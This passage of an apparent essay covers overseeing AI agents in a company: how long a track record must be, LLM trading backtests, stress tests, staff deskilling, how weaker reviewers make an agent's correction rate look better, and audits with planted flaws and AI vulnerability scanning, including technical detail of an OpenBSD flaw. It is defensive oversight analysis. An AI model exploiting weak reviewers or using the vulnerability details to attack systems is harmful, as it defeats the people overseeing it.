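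López de Prado, in *The Sharp Razor*, calculates how long a track record must be to show that a strategy with an observed annual Sharpe ratio of 2 has a true ratio above 1. Dividing both by √12 gives monthly ratios of 0.577 and 0.289, so the last factor is 32.5. With normal returns, the square bracket is 1.17 and n is about 39 months, or 3.24 years. With a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78, the bracket is 1.81 and n is about 60 months, or 4.99 years. Measuring normal returns daily instead of monthly shortens the required track record only slightly, to 2.73 years.

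The formula is weak because the analyst has to estimate skewness and kurtosis from the same record. If the record contains no crash, both estimates will be too mild. Suppose that half of the company's monthly gains are 0.5% and half are 1.5%. The average is still 1%, the standard deviation is 0.5%, and the monthly ratio is 2. The gains are symmetrical, so their skewness is zero, and their kurtosis is 1. The formula then implies that two months of data are enough to show that the true ratio is above zero, although the strategy loses money on average.

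With the crash included at its true frequency, the skewness would be about −10, but the owner can't learn this from the record until the crash has happened. If it happens in the 25th month, the average return drops to about −3% a month and the ratio becomes negative.

Lo's fund would also pass, because it has eight years of monthly returns and, with López de Prado's skewness and kurtosis, would need 5.3 to show that its ratio of 1.94 beats the index's 0.98. Its record also doesn't look especially lopsided, since its worst month was 3.8 standard deviations below the average and its best was 4.0 above it.

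Collecting more data is no practical solution for rare losses. Lo considers an event with a true probability of 5% a year. To estimate that probability with a standard error of one percentage point, an analyst would need

0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² = 475 years of data

The formula is still useful for rejecting records. If a record is too short even under the formula's mild assumptions, the owner can safely ignore its Sharpe ratio. The owner still has to find out what the agent holds even when the record is long enough.

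### AI trading strategies over six months and over twenty years

Developers of AI trading strategies have usually tested them on short records. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists several published systems, most of them tested on periods of three months to two years and some on fewer than ten stocks. The paper introduces FINSABER, a framework for testing such strategies on data from 2004 to 2024. The data include companies that later left the stock market, because testing only on today's successful companies makes almost any strategy look good.

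One of the systems is FinMem, in which a language model decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Its developers reported an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.679 for Tesla shares from October 2022 to April 2023. Over the longer period, Li and colleagues measured 0.641, compared with 0.630 for buying Tesla shares and keeping them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Only part of the drop can be attributed to the longer period. When Li and colleagues reran FinMem on the original six months, they got 0.927 with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.404 with the larger GPT-4o, so most of the advantage had disappeared before they extended the period. They note that the earlier studies left out details such as trading costs.

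Even if the original ratio of 2.679 was right, the record of about six months was too short to show that the true ratio was above 1. By the formula, with daily, normally distributed returns, that would take almost a year, while showing that the true ratio was above zero would take between four and five months. The six-month record was enough to put the true ratio above roughly 0.3 with 95% confidence, so the original claim was compatible with the 0.641 that came later.

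Tesla also had the best result of the four stocks that Li and colleagues re-examined. Lo shows that among five funds with no skill, the best one-year Sharpe ratio will average 1.16, and among 30 such funds it will average 2.04. Ratios vary more over shorter periods, so for six months these averages rise to about 1.6 and 2.9. Results for different stocks are not fully independent, but choosing the best of a few short records can still produce an impressive ratio by luck.

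To avoid this, Li and colleagues also used fixed rules to choose the stocks, and compared the average results of FinMem and another system, FinAgent, with buying and holding the same stocks. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios. Rising and falling years are those in which the S&P 500 gained or lost at least 20%.

| Test | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks chosen at random | 0.315 | −0.253 | 0.094 |
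| Stocks with strong recent returns | 0.384 | 0.025 | 0.104 |
| Rising years | 0.61 | −0.19 | 0.12 |
| Falling years | −0.28 | −0.97 | −0.38 |

Both systems took too little risk when the market rose and too much when it fell. FinAgent returned about 14% a year on the stocks with strong recent returns, the highest of any strategy, but with large swings.

These systems could only buy shares and sell the ones they held, so they were not in effect selling insurance against a crash. The experiment is evidence of a simpler problem: a short record may leave out the conditions in which an agent does badly. Even two decades contain few such conditions. Only 2008 clearly meets the definition of a falling year between 2004 and 2024, so the last row of the table is based on very little data.

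Li and colleagues tested models that are now well behind the best available, so we can't infer from their results how a current model would trade. Running a newer model on the same two decades wouldn't settle the question, because its training data may include accounts of events in that period, such as the 2008 crash. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that such data would have helped the AI strategies they tested, which lost anyway. But if a newer model won, the data would be an obvious alternative explanation.

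A live trial removes that advantage because nobody knows future prices, but it starts with no track record. After three months of daily returns, an agent would need an annual ratio of about 3.4 to show that its true ratio is above zero. For comparison, Goetzmann and colleagues calculated a ratio of only 4.26 for an imaginary team of analysts who always knew which half of the companies in each industry would do better over the coming year. If a trial runs several agents and reports the winner, the winner needs an even higher ratio.

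### What the holdings reveal on the first day

A reviewer could have found the risk in Lo's fund before it had any record at all. The first 2,300 contracts insured shares worth about $83 million at the strike, and the fund had $10 million. The reviewer could then have calculated the result for several falls in the index, which is a simple stress test:

| Fall in the index by the time the options expire | Fund's gain or loss | Share of capital |
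|---|---|---|
| None | +$1.1 million | +11% |
| 10% | −$1.6 million | −16% |
| 15% | −$6.1 million | −61% |
| 20% | −$10.5 million | −105% |

The S&P 500 had fallen by about 20% on a single day in October 1987, so the last row was plausible. The table also understates the fund's risk. The fund's broker would have demanded more collateral as the index fell, and could have forced it to close the position at a loss even if the market later recovered.

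A list of a fund's holdings does not always reveal the risk of a large loss. Chan and colleagues describe a second version of Lo's fund that never sells an option. It buys more of a stock when the price falls and sells some when it rises, using varying amounts of borrowed money. A reviewer of its monthly positions would probably think the fund was buying underpriced stocks, but its gains and losses follow the same pattern as those from selling put options. With 200 stocks in the portfolio, the pattern is very hard to see.

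A stress test of a trading agent should therefore include how the agent would respond as the market falls. The company can give the agent simulated prices that fall by 20% over several days, let it trade, and record how much it borrows and loses. An agent built on a language model may respond differently each time, so the company should repeat the test and focus on the worst runs.

The stress test should also assume that several things go wrong at once. Chan and colleagues describe how borrowing worsened the losses of 1998. As prices fell, the funds' collateral lost value and lenders withdrew credit, so the funds had to sell quickly, which pushed prices down further. Investments that had seemed unrelated also began to fall together. A test that lets one holding fall while the others stay steady would miss this.

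Many firms summarise risk in a single figure called value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example in 5% of weeks. Lo explains that this can mislead because a figure of $10 million for the coming week may combine a loss of $100 million if the market falls by 5% or more with a loss of $1 million if it doesn't. An owner deciding how closely to watch an agent needs to see the $100 million separately.

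Stress tests cover only the events that somebody thinks of. A limit built into the position itself also covers the others. If Lo's fund had also bought 2,300 put options with a strike of 340, it could not have lost more than $4.6 million on the trade, however far the market fell. Paying for those options would have used up part of its fee and lowered its monthly returns.

With such a limit in place, the company knows the most the agent can lose, so it can stop approving trades one by one. Raising the limit is a separate decision, and two years of steady gains are a poor reason to do it, because such gains can precede a large loss. Banks that defer traders' bonuses, and sometimes reclaim them, are responding to the same problem. Before raising the limit, the owner should repeat the stress test with the larger position and decide whether the company could survive the loss.

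## Loss of knowledge and skill in the organisation

Staff may forget what they know while agents do the work, and the company can't cap that loss the way it can cap a trading agent's losses. This harm differs from the others because all the agent's actions may be faultless. All 1,000 changes could be secure, tidy and correct, and the company could still end up with nobody who understands the billing code. The damage shows only when people have to judge a difficult change, repair something the agent can't, or carry on without the agent because its supplier has withdrawn the model.

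To detect a loss of knowledge and skill, the company has to look at its people. Skills they have may fade with disuse, newcomers may never learn them, and the reasons behind decisions may go unrecorded. The bound of 3/M does not help here either, since the share of harmful changes may really be zero.

### Skills that fade with disuse

Airline pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied the effect on pilots' skills by having 16 of them fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. According to Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still handle the controls and scan their instruments well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the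 aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues also cite earlier research in which pilots' thinking skills had deteriorated significantly after four months of inactivity.

The study tested 16 pilots in a simulator, so it is better evidence of which skills decline than of how quickly they decline. Reviewing code is nearly all thinking, so it is more like tracking the aircraft's position than handling the controls. Casner told Inside Science that the problem gets worse as automation becomes more capable, because pilots become further removed from the flying.

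The most direct measurement of such a loss under AI comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

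A difference found by a before-and-after study can have other causes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, a changed mix of patients and trends over time. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been more tired or rushed. On those figures, more than half of the later examinations used AI. If the endoscopists tended to use it for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the remaining patients would have fallen without any loss of skill. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could adjust only for those they had recorded.

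A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, at first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
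|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. For the experienced endoscopists, the data are compatible with anything between a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp and a 12% rise, so they may still have lost some skill. They also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, and may never have relied on it. The inexperienced group had about 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

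The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked unaided, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore think the loss may be temporary. If so, engineers at a company that had to give up its agent might regain their skills. But engineers review the agent's changes while it is doing most of the work, so even a temporary loss could weaken their reviews.

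### Newcomers who never learn

An experienced engineer may recover a lost skill with practice, but a newcomer who has always had an agent may never have learned it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly split 52 programmers into two groups and gave them two small tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. One group had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

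The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

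The way people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and took two and a half minutes longer. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions. The tasks also took at most 35 minutes, which is too short to show what happens over months.

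In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users produced more accurate code in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to extend their program without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. But they did worse once the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of that code.

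With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' code but understood it less well, a difference that a manager who looks only at results would miss. With the chatbot, students with more background knowledge also produced better code, so the weaker ones were easier to spot.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Even skilled engineers can't safely change a system if they don't know why it works the way it does. Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main aim of programming is for the programmers to build a "theory", his term for their understanding of how the program solves the problem. This theory lets them see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and therefore where to make the change.

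One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it. Group B had the full program text and extensive documentation, but in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure. That structure already had facilities for such extensions, and the documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group A's members saw the problem instantly and could propose simple solutions that fitted the existing design.

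Naur concluded that documentation can't fully convey a theory, because nobody can write down criteria for the relevant similarities, any more than for recognising a face or a tune. In his terms, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. He adds that its death becomes visible only when people ask for changes and nobody can respond intelligently. The harm therefore goes unrecognised until the system needs a difficult change.

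Suppose the company's discount rule excludes gift vouchers. An accountant explained a tax problem to an engineer, who put the exception in a prompt, and the agent implemented it correctly. Two years later, the engineer has left and nobody has kept the prompt. A colleague who wants to simplify the rule finds an exception with no apparent reason.

If an agent writes the code, nobody may ever have had the theory behind it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the usual controls assume an author whom colleagues can question later, whereas nobody is left to ask once an agent's session ends. It cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it.

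When a human owner abandons code, the people who take it over are usually experienced insiders who built up their knowledge while the owner was active. An agent that writes and repairs its own code leaves the organisation without such an insider when its supplier discontinues the model. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that when code merged by an agent needed a fix, the same agent made it 69.6% of the time.

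The evidence on how well people understand such code is rough. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) covers 33 students on a course where agents wrote the specification and the code. The median student read 30% of the generated code before committing it. Of the students, 61% said they didn't know where each feature was implemented, and 55% said they couldn't modify the code without the agent. Some blamed pressure to reach a target program size, which a company might not set.

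*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts and similar sources about professional developers. Their writers describe a loss of understanding that builds up unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass. People who have had this problem are more likely to write about it, so the review can't show how common it is.

Naur's example also predates tools that can read a whole code base and answer questions about it. An agent may well be able to explain how the voucher exception works, and perhaps rebuild much of what Naur called a theory. But if nobody recorded the tax problem, the agent can only guess at it, and an engineer may find the guess convincing.

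### How fast organisations forget

Economists have estimated how fast manufacturers lose production experience. In the simplest model,

experience this month = (1 − δ) × experience last month + output this month

where δ is the share forgotten each month. If costs depend more on recent output than on older output, δ is above zero.

The estimates vary enormously, even for the same American shipyards of the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* reports an estimate from 1990 of 15% to 25% a month, and attributes a later one of 3% to 6% to Peter Thompson. In his own abstract, though, Thompson (2007) writes that the rates are much smaller than previously reported and "may well be zero". Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found strong support for forgetting at an aircraft manufacturer. The table shows what these rates would mean if production stopped completely:

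| Forgotten each month | Experience left after 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18% | 3% |
| 15% | 38% | 14% |
| 6% | 69% | 48% |
| 3% | 83% | 69% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

These figures concern the cost of building ships and aircraft, so the company can't simply apply them to its engineers' understanding of software. But in the model, if the engineers cut their own coding to a fifth of its former level, their experience eventually falls to a fifth too, for any δ above zero. The value of δ determines only how long this takes. If δ is 5% a month, 63% of their experience would be left after one year, so a measurement at that point would understate the eventual loss.

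A few people who stay in practice may be enough to preserve much of an organisation's knowledge and skill. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes research on two aircraft makers where supervisors and managers took the place of striking workers on the production line. Costs rose slightly around the time of the strike and then quickly returned to their usual level.

### Which skills a company can safely drop

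Few people worry that most programmers can't write machine instructions by hand, because compilers generate them reliably. A company could reasonably ask why it should pay engineers to keep up skills that an agent can replace. Practice takes time, and engineers can easily look up much of what they forget. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect low-level code writing, such as remembering the syntax of functions, to matter less as AI tools spread.

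But the comparison with compilers works only if the company can know that the tool is reliable without using the skills it gives up. Compilers have precise specifications and decades of use behind them. The company knows how reliable its agent is mainly from its own engineers' reviews, which depend on several of those skills. Even with those reviews, the record doesn't yet show that the agent is reliable when it comes to slow harms such as security flaws.

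Shen and Tamkin identify the first four skills in this table. The last follows from Naur's argument.

| Skill | What a reviewer needs it for | Safe to let fade? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering syntax | Very little | Mostly |
| Reading code | Seeing what a change does and what it leaves out | No |
| Debugging | Finding out why a result is wrong | No |
| Understanding concepts | Judging whether the approach suits the task | No |
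| Knowing why the system is as it is | Telling a necessary exception from a mistake | No |

*Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) describes a theoretical model in which basic literacy and advanced expertise keep their value while AI replaces the skills in between. If this is right, a company needs fewer people with intermediate skills. But engineers usually become experts by doing some years of intermediate work. A company that gives all that work to an agent will need another way to train the people who will supervise it.

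The company can let more knowledge and skill lapse where an independent check gives a definite answer. If each day's invoices have to match the bank's records to the cent, nobody needs to be able to add them up by hand. No comparable check would reveal that a permission rule is missing or that a design will be hard to change.

### Why the record looks cleaner as reviewers weaken

A reviewer who understands less finds fewer faults, and the agent's track record then contains fewer corrections. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well people find faults in code depending on how they came to know it. Each of the 35 participants wrote one small Java program by hand and another with an AI chatbot, then looked for faults that the researchers had planted in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen.

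Participants found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in unseen code. They didn't make up for their weaker understanding of the AI's code by checking it more thoroughly as they produced it. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in the amount of testing, and ten participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially.

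Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 changes the company's agent proposes contain a fault that a reviewer could find. The engineers start out knowing the code as well as if they had written it. Over time they know it only through the agent, and finally they hardly know it at all. If they find faults at the three rates from the experiment, the company gets these results:

| How well reviewers know the code | Corrections per 1,000 changes | Faults that get through |
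|---|---|---|
| As if they had written it | 177 | 23 |
| As if they had produced it with AI | 160 | 40 |
| As if they had never seen it | 134 | 66 |

The agent hasn't changed, but its correction rate has fallen by a quarter, and almost three times as many faults get through. Under Weber and Taneja's rule for promoting agents, with a 15% ceiling on the correction rate, this agent would fail at the start and could pass at the end only because its reviewers had got worse. If the company then reduces review, the engineers will get even less practice.

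The experiment's programs were tiny and the participants knew there were faults to find, so the percentages are only illustrative. Participants also raised more false alarms in unseen code, which would add some corrections to the record. Even counting the false alarms, they marked fewer places per planted fault in unseen code (0.77) than in their own (0.91).

A less skilled team also traces fewer late harms back to the changes that caused them, which lowers M even for changes that are years old. Another quarter with no reported harms is then weaker evidence of safety than the last one.

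The manager can't tell from a falling correction rate whether the agent is improving or the reviewers are getting worse. The company can distinguish the two by planting known faults in some changes and removing them before release. The share of faulty changes is roughly the correction rate divided by the share of planted faults that reviewers find. In the last row of the table, that is 13.4% / 66.9% = 20%, the same as at the start. To have an 80% chance of detecting a decline from 88.5% to 66.9% in the share they find, the company would need to plant about 55 faults in each period, or roughly one a week for a year.

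### What a manager can do now

The most direct way to measure skill loss is a drill without AI. Every three months, for example, each engineer gets a real fault from a system they are responsible for, and has to find the cause and repair it unaided. The interval is a judgement based on pilots whose thinking skills had deteriorated after four months. The drill should concentrate on diagnosis and design, since syntax matters little, and the manager should record how long it took and whether the repair worked. Someone also has to supervise the drill. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, which was run online, 35% of the participants who had to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after a stricter warning.

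Newcomers need more than a quarterly drill because they have to build the skill first. They could do a fixed share of their ordinary tasks by hand and, for some of the others, ask the agent only for explanations.

An explanation test takes a few minutes before a merge. Balepur and colleagues used a language model to write questions about each student's own program, and a company could do the same for an engineer who is about to approve a change. Their questions about what a piece of code is for, and how the program would behave if that piece changed, seem well suited to review. The engineer should answer without the agent and explain both the reason for the change and its effect. The company can store that reason and the prompt with the change. This won't preserve everything Naur meant by a theory, but it would have saved the explanation for the voucher exception.

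Asking engineers whether they understand the code is a weaker substitute. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated their understanding of their own code and the AI's the same, even though participants on average found fewer faults in the AI's code.

The manager should also count how many people can change each system. Software teams have long used the record of who wrote which code to estimate a "truck factor", the number of people whose departure would stall a project. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) argues that this estimate is meaningless for AI-generated code, because someone whose name is on a thousand lines may understand all of them or none.

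The count should therefore include only people who have recently changed or repaired that system without an agent, in a drill or in ordinary work. The count might be four for the login page and one for billing, even if eight engineers approve billing changes every week. In that case, the company should train a second person on billing before the first one leaves, and it shouldn't yet relax the review of billing changes.

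## Finding late harms before they surface by themselves

Once a second engineer knows the billing code, the company can ask that engineer to review billing changes it merged months ago. So far, the company's changes have added to M only by getting older, which takes years if the mean lag is four years. Reviewing old changes can replace some of that waiting.

### Auditing old changes at random

In a retrospective audit, people examine old actions in far more depth than the original reviewers did. Suppose two engineers draw 300 of the 1,000 changes at random. For each one, they list what could go wrong, log in as one customer and request another's records, and try other ways to break the code. They find a share s of the real flaws in those changes.

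When the audit starts, somebody has already recognised the harm of a flawed change with probability F(a). If nobody has, the auditors find the flaw with probability s. An audited change therefore contributes

F(a) + s × (1 − F(a))

to M instead of just F(a). The gain is s × (1 − F(a)), so a clean audit of k changes adds up to k × s. If s is 0.5, the gain is 300 × 0.5 × 0.94 = 141. M rises from about 60 to about 200, and the upper bound on the share of flawed changes falls from 5% to about 1.5%. Without an audit, the same 1,000 changes would need nearly eight more months with no recognised harm to reach that bound.

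If the auditors find one flaw, the bound is about 2.4%. That is still less than half the bound the company could claim from a clean record without an audit, and the company can repair the flaw before a stranger finds it.

Audits are most valuable for recent work. If the developer replaced the agent's model halfway through the six months, the bound for the 500 changes by the current model is about 20% without an audit. If all 300 audited changes come from those 500, the bound falls to 1.9%.

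The sample has to be random within the group of changes the owner wants to draw conclusions about, because engineers who choose for themselves may pick code they know well. The owner may also want a separate search of the riskiest changes, which will probably find more flaws per hour. But a clean result from that search is little evidence about the changes everybody assumed were harmless.

### Why the best-hidden flaws survive an audit

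The figure of 0.5 is an average, and the flaws that stay hidden longest are usually also the ones that auditors miss. Suppose flaws come in two kinds, easy and hard, in equal numbers. The table shows the effect of a clean audit of 300 changes on each kind. (The detection rates and lags are invented.)

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Share the audit finds | 90% | 10% |
| Mean lag | 1 year | 7 years |
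| M before and after the audit | 213, then 425 | 35, then 64 |
| Upper bound before and after | 1.4%, then 0.7% | 8.6%, then 4.7% |

An owner who uses the average s would report a bound of just over 1%, but the record is compatible with nearly 5% of changes having a hard flaw. If the audited changes had contained ten easy flaws and ten hard ones, the auditors would have found nine of the easy ones and one of the hard ones. Nine of the ten remaining flaws would be hard, and the mean lag of the ten would be close to seven years.

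We should expect this pattern in real code, because customers and auditors are both unlikely to find a flaw that needs a strange input or sits on a page few people use. An extreme example is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's project to secure important software, reports that automated tests had run the flawed line five million times without catching the problem. The tests had an s of practically zero for this flaw, so millions of runs added practically nothing to M.

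Repeating the same kind of check is therefore a poor way to audit. The auditors should use methods that the original tests and reviewers did not.

### Planting flaws to measure the audit

The owner can measure s by planting flaws. An engineer who isn't taking part in the audit adds known flaws to copies of some old changes and mixes the copies into the sample. If the auditors find 20 of 40 planted flaws, the estimate of s is 0.5. Because of chance, the true value could be from about 0.35 to 0.65, which would put the bound on real flaws between 1.9% and 1.2%.

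The American defence research agency DARPA did this on a large scale in a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software, and the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%), compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier.

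The 86% counts any flaw that at least one of the seven systems found, so a single system would have a lower s. Many of the planted flaws were also fairly easy to find. *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, reports that fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs until something crashes, could find 34 of the 63 without any language model. In some projects, the organisers had meant to test repair, not detection. The blog daniel.haxx.se, by the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, describes flaws planted in curl, apparently for the same contest, including a "rather crude" error in code for a made-up protocol.

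Flaws that have survived for years in real software are rarely crude, so measuring s on crude flaws will overestimate it. A company can create more realistic test cases by undoing past fixes for serious flaws in a copy of its code.

The test should cover the whole audit process, because many of the contest's misses had little to do with recognising a flaw. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably crashed some of the systems. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that ran each test once discarded a correct finding. Some systems also treated five separate flaws as one because only their line numbers differed.

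The repairs also need checking. *SoK* tested two AI repair tools from 2025 and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check. Of these patches, 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's were still wrong. Some prevented the crash but left its cause in place. A repair that follows an audit is a new action, so it should enter the track record with an age of zero.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

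Planted flaws may differ from real ones however carefully the engineer chooses them. Capture-recapture avoids this problem by using only real flaws. Biologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in the next catch. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI, credits Eick and colleagues with applying the method to software inspection.

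Suppose two auditors search the same code separately. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If she also found two thirds of all the flaws, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different flaws, so about five remain. The same numbers give an s of 67% for the first auditor and 50% for the second. With counts this small, the true number of remaining flaws could be anything from zero to about eleven.

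The company needs to record which flaws each auditor found, because it can't calculate the overlap from the two totals alone. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) shows how to estimate a defect rate without knowing the overlap, but the method needs data from several inspected items, while capture and recapture can work with one.

The formula assumes that a flaw found by one auditor is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second. This fails when some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 50 flaws, 20 of them easy and 30 hard, and each auditor finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each will find about 21, with 16 or 17 in common. The formula then gives a total of about 27, so the auditors conclude that only one or two flaws remain when there are about 25.

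Statisticians have developed versions that allow for such differences. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types, by whether flaws differ in how easy they are to find and whether testers differ in skill. These versions need more than two lists. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors, which is a lot for a small company.

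*Context Engineering* also suggests that two or three structured passes find nearly all defects. That may be true of easy defects, but if each pass has a 10% chance of finding a hard one, three independent passes have only a 27% chance of finding it. Passes by the same AI model are unlikely to be independent, so the second auditor should be a person, a different model or a different kind of tool.

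Capture and recapture also gives no estimate when neither auditor finds anything, because the formula then divides zero by zero. The owner has to go back to planted flaws to learn whether the auditors could have found anything.

### What AI search has found, and at what cost

An audit of 300 changes at two hours each takes 600 hours of skilled work. AI models can now do some of this work far more cheaply. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model found flaws that had survived for decades in heavily inspected software.

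The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 1998 its developers added a feature that lets a computer report exactly which pieces of a message it has received. The code kept a list of gaps, and when a new report came in, it checked the end of the reported range but not the start, which was normally harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the range started both before a gap and after the last piece received, which looks impossible. But the code compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, and a start about two billion positions away made the subtraction overflow, so both conditions appeared true. An attacker could therefore crash a machine remotely.

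The FFmpeg flaw started as a harmless oversight in 2003 and became a vulnerability when developers reorganised the code in 2010. Triggering it requires a video frame divided into 65,536 slices, while ordinary videos use only a handful. Carlini and colleagues did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

The researchers gave the model a copy of the program and asked it to find a vulnerability, then had another copy of the model check whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. At up to $20 a run, the company could search each of its 300 sampled changes once for at most $6,000.

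Carlini and colleagues told each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. This saves money but removes the overlap that capture-recapture needs to estimate how many flaws were missed. A company could have two different models search the same small part of its code to get an estimate, and divide up the rest.

Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source flaws its models have found. A dashboard by Anthropic (2026) gives these figures for 2 November 2026:

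| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without such a review | 5,087 |
| Known to have been repaired | 629 |

The 94.2% is the share of reported flaws that were real, while s is the share of real flaws that the search finds. A scanner that reports one flaw correctly and misses 99 has a confirmation rate of 100% but an s of 1%. Nobody knows how many flaws are still in OpenBSD, so these figures don't give the company a usable s.

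Even as a measure of accuracy, the 94.2% figure may not apply to the 31,590 findings that the firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones. The figure also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gives an earlier count for 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers had confirmed 90.6% of them as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

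Software maintainers can be much less impressed. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (November 2026), Stenberg reported that Anthropic's scanning service had sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five (11%) as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 91% of the reports identified a real problem. Three others were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Curl has recently raised its threshold for what counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic itself had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity.

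Outside critics have also asked for more data. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, written with David Lie in April, objected that Anthropic had not published how often the model raised false alarms. The later counts only partly address this objection because they cover just the reviewed findings. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) still called it suspicious that so few of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic says maintainers need time to prepare repairs before attackers learn of the flaws.

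The kind of flaw matters more to the company than these totals. Carlini and colleagues mainly describe memory errors, partly because a testing tool can confirm them automatically when the program crashes. A missing permission check, like the one in change 212, causes no crash. Anthropic's list includes a few such flaws, such as one in Gitea, a program for hosting code, but the company should still plant flaws of this kind and see how many its scanner finds.

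### Whether search will shorten future lags

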